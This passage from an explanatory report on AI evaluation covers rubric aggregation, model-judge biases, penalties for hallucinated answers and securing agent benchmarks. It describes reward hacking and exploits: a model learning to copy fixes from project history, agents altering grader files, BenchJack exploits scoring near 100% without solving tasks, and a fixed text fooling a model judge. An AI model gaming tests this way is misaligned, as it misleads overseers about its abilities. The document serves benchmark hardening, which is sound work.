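The study's remedy, ProRubric, keeps the content of the criteria but changes how they combine into a score. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five groups. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

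In the chest-pain example, calling an ambulance and naming a heart attack might form one group worth 15 points, the other causes and the hospital tests a second worth 10, and the remaining advice a third worth 15. The short answer still scores 0.375. The long answer loses its credit for naming a heart attack, so its score falls from 0.75 to 25/40, or 0.625, which is still higher than the short answer's. But if the third group earns nothing when the advice could delay urgent care, the long answer drops to 10/40, or 0.25.

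In one of the study's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria, which ProRubric turned into four groups. An answer fails the group on possible causes if it gives only harmless explanations.

| How the reward was computed | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
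| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

ProRubric improved on the weighted sum by both measures, but its appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, showed the same pattern. This is partly because the untrained model gives cautious answers, which rarely violate the physicians' criteria but also miss most of what a full answer should contain. It is also partly because the group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by completing another, and extra material still earns points.

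The evidence for strict grouping is weaker than the evidence against the plain sum. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall mark worked about as well as ProRubric, and so did partial credit within each group (36.3). Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. None of these versions rewards a criterion on its own.

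A weighted sum can work for some tasks. When the researchers trained models on other subjects with the plain sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and professional writing. On ResearchQA, where a good answer surveys a whole field, the plain sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). In a list of methods, nine good entries may reasonably make up for a missing tenth, but dietary advice can't make up for failing to tell a patient that they need an ambulance.

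### What misleads a model judge

Even a well-designed rubric depends on a judge applying it properly, and model judges have known weaknesses. The best documented is a bias towards long answers. AlpacaEval, an early benchmark, had GPT-4 choose between a model's answer and one from a reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed that the same model could win 22.9% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed. When they used a regression to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

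This correction did not protect the benchmark for long. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model" that gives the same fixed text in reply to every question. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the weakness is a security flaw as well as a bias.

Those judges are long out of date, but newer ones still disagree about what makes a good answer. In the September study, both judges compared science answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on a weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra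 length. A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement, because the evaluator has to decide how much detail the reader wants.

Judges also differ in strictness. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a judge with its own judge, which was aligned with physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the rubric is the same.

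A model used as a grader may also favour work by related models. Patwardhan and colleagues used GPT-5 to build an automatic grader for GDPval and found that it agreed less with human experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. They connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Some of the difference may instead arise because the experts also agreed less with one another when a model's work was close to human quality.

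Other errors pass because the rubric has no criterion that covers them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and graded both versions. Clinicians who reviewed a sample said in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks often gave both versions the same score. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

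More specific rubrics did better, mainly because they listed facts for the judge to check. In a separate test, when Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. But a rubric can't list every false statement a model might make. Farrow and colleagues also had a model check answers against retrieved sources. This caught some of the errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers.

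### Checking the judge and the rubric

Defenders of graded judgement usually start by comparing the judge with experts. That comparison means little unless we know how well the experts agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the September study scored the average physician at 0.65, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.62 and GPT-4.1 at 0.71. By that standard, a model judge can already stand in for an additional physician.

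GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look because Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

The physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and split on borderline ones. Replacing lenient physicians would hardly reduce this disagreement, because differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but that genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Evaluators could make grading somewhat more consistent by writing fuller scenarios, although missing information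 accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Measuring agreement with experts tests the judge one criterion at a time, so it can't reveal that the criteria add up to a misleading total. In the September study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the criteria about as well as a physician but still gave a higher coverage score to a model whose answers had become worse. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a set of physicians' criteria out of training.

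Held-out criteria stop being independent once a model is trained on similar ones. When the researchers added a criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness with ProRubric rose from 36.8 to 43.1. But the new criterion was so close to what the physicians' criteria measured that the researchers did not count the gain as part of their method.

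A second judge from another model family is cheaper than a panel of doctors and can give an early warning. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, the judge from the reward's family passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the weighted sum, that share was between 44% and 46%. If the gap between two judges widens during training, the model may be learning to satisfy one of them instead of improving its answers.

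Evaluators can also edit responses and check whether the score changes as it should. Neither paraphrasing a response nor swapping the order of two answers in a comparison should change the score. The September study counted a blind preference only if the judge made the same choice in both orders. But a stable score isn't enough, because the flawed medical reward also passed the paraphrase test, changing by only about one point. The researchers found the fault when they deleted the key advice and the reward hardly fell.

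FrontierCode (Lu and colleagues) applies a similar idea to the rubric itself. It reports 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but describes this figure in one place as a comparison of false acceptances with SWE-Bench Pro and in another as covering all misclassifications. The procedure is easier to assess than the figure. Each task's creator writes a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tries to get it accepted, then checks that the rubric accepts a valid solution that differs from the official one. The creator also writes four solutions of different quality so that reviewers can check whether the scores rank them correctly.

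## The case for penalising wrong answers at a stated price

Most of the strict checks described so far give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models still hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

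A date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a wrong date loses no points, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The same reasoning applies to any question where at least one answer might be right, so abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, reviews ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including SWE-bench, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a model judge marks replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so an invented answer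 can still score higher than an admission of not knowing.

The review dates from mid-2025 and includes a ranking that stopped updating that year, but the practice continues. *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, calculates its Intelligence Index. Two of the index's current benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a revised Humanity's Last Exam, count only successes.

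Accuracy scoring can put a less reliable model first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined most of the questions. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead by 13.9 to 12.9.

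OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the main accuracy benchmarks need new scoring, because adding separate hallucination tests would change little while hundreds of better-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

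p − (1 − p)L

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

The table applies this rule to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of the 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. One scale is a linear rescaling of the other, so they rank models identically.

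Examiners have long used penalties like this on people. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university entrance test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question. A blind guess was worth 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0 points on average, the same as a blank. A student who could rule out one option had a 1 in 4 chance of being right and gained 0.0625 points on average by guessing. Over 40 such questions, a cautious student who left them all blank would score an average of 2.5 points less than an equally knowledgeable classmate who guessed, so even with this mild penalty, scores partly reflected students' willingness to take risks.

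The SAT's penalty was just large enough to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing. The same reasoning gives a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a question about Kalai's birthday, where a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. An evaluator who deducts 1 or 3 points has to justify the larger penalty by the harm a false answer does to someone who believes it.

### Telling the model the price

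Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the question includes that penalty and an instruction to abstain when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess. Students usually know how an exam scores wrong answers, and an open rubric gives a model the same information.

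Stating the penalty for wrong answers can change a model's behaviour even when that penalty is zero. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only right answers counted, the share of SimpleQA questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of the 20.2% scored by o4-mini, an older model that had led earlier because it guessed more often.

Their main experiment tested whether a developer would have reason to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

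| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the check, the share of questions GPT-5 got wrong fell from 44% to 14%, while the share it got right fell only from 49% to 42%. The share wrong is its accuracy minus its score under a penalty of 1. Per 100 questions, it gave up 7 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it lowered all four scores.

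Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself. With a penalty of 1, the check helped every model, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, presumably because GPT-5 could decide for itself which questions to skip.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved scores slightly when the question stated a penalty of zero (from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5). Abstaining was pointless under that rule, so in this version of the check the model picked the better of its two answers instead. We therefore can't use these gains to judge whether abstaining is worthwhile.

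### When saying nothing scores best

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have outscored them.

Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, and the arithmetic supports them. At a penalty of L, a model scores below zero exactly when it gets less than L/(1 + L) of its attempted questions right. So all four models correctly answered fewer than 75% of the questions they attempted at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In every comparison but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

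A model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right can avoid a negative average score at any stated penalty, by declining every question on which it would expect to lose points. In the film quiz described earlier, a wrong answer lost 5 points, and a model that answered everything and got 80% right averaged −0.2. Suppose that model gives half its answers a 99% chance of being right and the rest a 61% chance, and that these estimates are accurate. If it is told the penalty and answers only the first half, it averages +0.47 over the whole quiz.

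But a negative score doesn't show that the evaluator set the right penalty. One SimpleQA question is about the years in which a Mexican politician was vice president, and it is hard to see why a wrong answer should do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Anyone who chose a trivia assistant by its score at that penalty would prefer one that never answered. The test is punitive for that use, even though its result is correct evidence that the models are overconfident. The same penalty might suit an assistant that tells engineers how much weight a lift can carry.

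High penalties also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the questions it answers and loses 9 points for each error. Its average per answer should be 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects 6% of the right answers, only 89.3% of answers count as right and the average falls to −0.07. Each false rejection lowers the model's total by 10 points, compared with 1 under accuracy scoring. An evaluator should therefore be surer of the answer key before raising the penalty.

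Kalai and colleagues recommend testing a model at several penalties. This shows how its caution changes with the stakes, and a buyer can look at the score for the penalty that best fits their own use.

### A benchmark that subtracts for errors

The best-known benchmark of this kind is probably *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models must answer from memory. The score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Abstaining scores 0, and so does a partly correct answer, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8.

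AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, but it isn't an open rubric because its instructions don't state the size of the penalty. They state only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that follows them sensibly might still use a confidence threshold of 30% or 90% when the scoring rewards 50%.

At its launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct 0.5 points for each wrong answer instead. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. But lowering the penalty also lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. Low scores alone don't justify that change, which should be made because errors do less harm than the evaluator had assumed.

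Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new set with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The best score at launch, on the old questions, was 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would no longer rank near the top.

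The choice of penalty still affects close rankings. On the old questions in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, but Astra also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. At a penalty of 0.5, Astra would have led by about 7 points, and at a penalty of 3, Argon would have led by more than 20. These figures assume that both models would have answered the same questions at any penalty, but stating the penalty might change which questions they answer.

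Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model failed to get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. A model can do very well on this measure while knowing little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking.

The overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. Under this weighting, a right answer can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, much like Claude Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, or 57%, and it scores 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 index points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy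 rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, and its total falls to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points. The net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 68.

Other benchmarks penalise errors in longer pieces of work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This gives an agent a reason to leave out claims it can't support, but no reason to abstain from the whole task, because submitting no document also earns zero.

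Kalai and colleagues most want new scoring for existing benchmarks, and this has also begun on a small scale. Artificial Analysis now has a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that includes an option to decline.

### What a single price leaves out

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model could adjust well to printed penalties and still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them. They reply that a printed penalty makes the scoring unambiguous, whereas a model that scores badly under a hidden one may have assumed a different penalty. They accept that hidden penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognises a serious risk. An evaluator can also run the same questions with the penalty printed and with it hidden.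 GPT-5's rise from 0.05 to 0.18 gives some idea of how far its usual caution was from what a penalty of 1 required.

A second difficulty is that errors do different amounts of harm. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually harmless compared with misstating the capacity of a lift, and an evaluator can allow for that by penalising wrong answers to the lift question more heavily. But overstating the lift's capacity is much more dangerous than understating it, and a single penalty for the question treats both errors alike. Kalai and colleagues agree that such harms are hard to assess. Their scheme also does not cover refusals of harmful requests, where the correct answer may be the dangerous one.

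People also express doubt in ways that are neither an answer nor an abstention. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a question about who first proposed "fake barns", a thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet. The instructions count the reply as no attempt, so it gets the same score as a blank, although it leaves a reader with only two names to check.

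Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". One alternative is to ask the model for a numerical confidence with each answer, as Humanity's Last Exam does, and measure how well those figures match its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on such a measure by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. A user who ignored the confidence figures would still be left with false answers.

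### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into the reward during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, using four-option questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for abstaining varied between training runs. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

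| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for not answering, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, while Granite stopped answering altogether. Their starting abilities probably explain the difference. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, which would have given it an average score of −0.06, so it could score higher by never answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average of 0.35, so never answering would have lowered its average.

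Granite could have done slightly better by staying selective. At a reward of 0, it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of them right, or 71%, which is above the 65% threshold. Answering only those 21 would have earned about 0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for answering none. The test had only about 100 questions, so that gap may be due to chance, but it shows how little reward Granite could have gained by learning when to answer. A developer who reuses a reward that worked on a stronger model may end up with a model that stays silent.

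Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics questions. It almost never abstained before training (0.03% of the time), so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reward training, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Granite without the extra step, trained with a somewhat higher reward for abstaining, got 66% right and 34% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the version that never abstained would average 0.32 points per question and the one that did would average 0.09. The version that abstained would score higher only if the penalty were nearly 4 points.

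## The case for securing the test against exploitation

A penalty for wrong answers has no effect if the grader doesn't detect them. An agent that can run programs might get full marks, however high the penalty, by altering a file that the grader reads or by finding the answer key in a folder nobody meant it to open.

Some researchers therefore treat the evaluation of a capable agent as a security problem. The designer assumes the agent will take the easiest route to a high score, so before releasing the test, the designer tries to close the routes that bypass the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and describe BenchJack, a tool they built at the University of California, Berkeley, to search benchmarks for such routes.

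Wang and colleagues object to running the test first and looking for cheating in the transcripts afterwards. They say this adds a cost to every run, the available detectors are unreliable, and the evaluator learns about a fault only after an agent has used it. Early checking matters even more when the score is also a training reward. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. It had learned to look up the original programmers' fix in the project's history.

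### Eight design faults

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. They also wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The table pairs each class with a precaution based on the checklist. A container, mentioned in the first row, is a closed-off software environment for running a program.

| Design fault | What goes wrong | Precaution |
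|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent and the grader work in the same place, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. | Run the grader outside the agent's container. |
| Reachable answers | The agent can open or download the reference solution. | Keep answers out of the agent's files. |
| Agent's text run as code | The grader executes what the agent wrote instead of only reading it. | Treat the answer as plain data and check its format. |
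| Judge open to instructions | A model judge can mistake part of an answer for grading instructions. | Mark clearly where the answer begins and ends. |
| Loose text matching | The grader looks for a short answer anywhere in the response, so a list of guesses can pass. | Try the matching rule on wrong answers. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than success, or skips the check for some tasks. | Submit empty answers and see whether any pass. |
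| Trusted output | The grader accepts a result, such as a test log, that the agent could have written or changed. | Copy the work elsewhere before inspecting it. |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need, such as full control of the machine. | Grant only the access each task requires. |

Tests that share an environment with the agent's code often also accept the output from that environment. SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepts the results reported there, so an agent could submit code that changes those results without fixing the bug. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, had a gap in its scoring logic. If the scoring program crashed on a submission, the software recorded no score instead of counting the attempt as a failure.

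### One fault, every task

BenchJack uses a coding agent, Claude Code, to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps the places where the grader handles anything a test-taker produces. It then searches those places for the eight faults, and finally writes an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent, and can use only the information and actions a model would have during the test. Wang and colleagues have the agent run the exploit because a score is easier to check than a claimed fault.

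BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, on subjects from software repair to web browsing, and found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, its exploits scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which has more varied tasks. There, the exploit worked on all the database questions but not on the whole benchmark.

The 219 flaws differ widely in importance. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, a fault in one task can add at most 0.2 points to a score, while a fault in the shared grading software can add 100. Shared environments and trusted output were the most common causes of the benchmark-wide exploits. Neither model judges open to instructions nor excessive permissions were the main weakness in any of the ten, though excessive permissions can make other faults worse.

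Hao Wang, who led the work, said in an interview for Buntz (2026), *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that traditional software projects had an explicit stage for system design and that many developers of agent benchmarks skip it.

### Attack, repair and attack again

Wang and colleagues next tried to repair the benchmarks automatically, using a second coding agent that studied each exploit and changed the benchmark to block it. The original exploits then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

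The researchers continued with those four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. In each round, BenchJack attacked the latest version and the other agent fixed the flaws BenchJack had exploited. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly all to under 10% on each benchmark, and to zero on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on ordinary desktop programs.

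SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, were among the benchmarks that could still be exploited after the first repair. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' basic design. If the agent and the grader share an environment, a repair may protect one file but leave the agent able to change others that affect the result. The designer has to move the grader somewhere the agent can't reach, which means rebuilding part of the benchmark.

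Harbor (2026), the software that runs Terminal-Bench, introduced an option in May to run the agent and the grader in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off environments. The grader's sandbox receives only the files the task's author has listed. But the grader can no longer inspect programs the agent has left running. If a task asks the agent to start a web server and keep it running, its author has to find another way to check the work.

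The researchers chose the four benchmarks for the repair loop because the first repair had worked on them, so three rounds might not fix a typical benchmark. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more to exploit. In April, according to Buntz, an earlier exploit by the same group scored 73% on OSWorld, and the May version scored nearly 100%. An evaluator who had relied on the April attack would have thought that about a quarter of the benchmark was safe.

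A repair can lower the exploit rate while also making the grader reject good work. A grader that failed every submission would have an exploit rate of zero. After each repair, the evaluator should also run the new grader on solutions already known to be good.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

A year before BenchJack, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published a broader list of checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. The checklist groups the requirements for a sound result under task validity and outcome validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it did the task.

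The false acceptances and false rejections in the formula for the observed pass rate are failures of outcome validity. Failures of task validity change the meaning of p, the share of tasks a model does properly, because an agent can succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

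Zhu and colleagues' simplest example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. But the database also stays the same if the agent does nothing. They found that an agent returning empty responses passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

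The airline set has 50 tasks, and an idle agent passes the 19 in which the customer requests something forbidden. Suppose two agents each score 50%, or 25 tasks. One refuses all 19 forbidden requests but completes only 6 of the 31 permitted ones. The other refuses only 5 of the forbidden requests but completes 20 of the permitted ones. The first is nearly useless to customers and the second regularly breaks the airline's rules, but they get the same score. Reporting separate scores for forbidden and permitted requests would show the difference.

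Wang and colleagues recommend testing every benchmark with an agent that gives only empty responses, and they count any task it passes as flawed. Some of those tasks may be there to test whether an agent refuses, and it is better to make them require an explicit refusal than to delete them. If only permitted requests remained, an agent that agreed to everything could get full marks. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, and the model has to state that it can't do them.

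An agent that always declared the task impossible could still pass that 8%, so the evaluator needs more than one baseline. Another useful baseline is an agent that lists every possible answer. For a few τ-bench tasks, the grader only checked whether the response contained certain words, so an agent that copied the whole database into its response would also have passed them. Zhu and colleagues put the combined score inflation on the airline tasks at 40%.

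Pilot runs can reveal less obvious faults. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. In repeated trial runs, agents kept passing one type of attack, which seemed too easy. They could reach a supposedly protected server without attacking the website, and closing this shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%. A second, larger fault was that the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log, where a command can appear without having been carried out. This had inflated results by 32.5%.

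*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how to design a test around the checklist from the start. Its agents try to improve on published machine-learning results without ever seeing the final test data. A separate agent computes the score with standard code, and another reads every transcript for signs of gaming.

### Audits also find good work that failed

Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked properly because they used live websites that had changed since the benchmark's release. In one example from *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the research, the grader looked for a page element labelled `search-date`. The website had dropped that label, so the grader failed agents that had done everything right.

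According to Zhu and colleagues, these broken checks lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in the Chrome section. The checks were broken for 13 of the section's 46 tasks, or 28%, so UI-TARS would have had to pass all 13 with working checks to lose that much. These tasks make up less than 4% of the full benchmark, so the effect on the overall score was much smaller.

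In July 2025, XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified after addressing more than 300 problems, including changed websites and ambiguous instructions. Epoch AI notes that the developers have since changed another 10% of the instructions, which makes it hard to compare scores over time.

τ-bench had the same mixture of problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version hosted at Princeton University, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the others had wrong answer keys, and some required the agent to break the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy said it couldn't cancel. The developers of *τ-bench* now tell people to use its successor, τ²-bench, which includes corrections to the code.

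*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points on the repaired version, 2.1. Closing loopholes should lower scores, so the rise suggests that loopholes were not the main defect. The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old order and the new, so the defects had affected the scores much more than the order.

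Designers who look only for exploits can miss graders that reject correct answers, or even create them. The Agent-Eval Checklist recommends exact or near-exact matching for short answers. That stops an agent from passing with a list of guesses, but a designer who applied it carelessly could recreate the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12". Wang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, although the audit mainly found that correct solutions were rejected. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is more balanced because it also checks whether the grader accepts equivalent wordings and every outcome that counts as success.

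Terminal-Bench now handles both kinds of error by releasing numbered versions. If its maintainers change a task's instructions or the agent's environment, developers have to run their agents again. If the maintainers only loosen a grader that was too strict or close a loophole in one, they can regrade the saved work. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed 8.

### From a possible exploit to an inflated score

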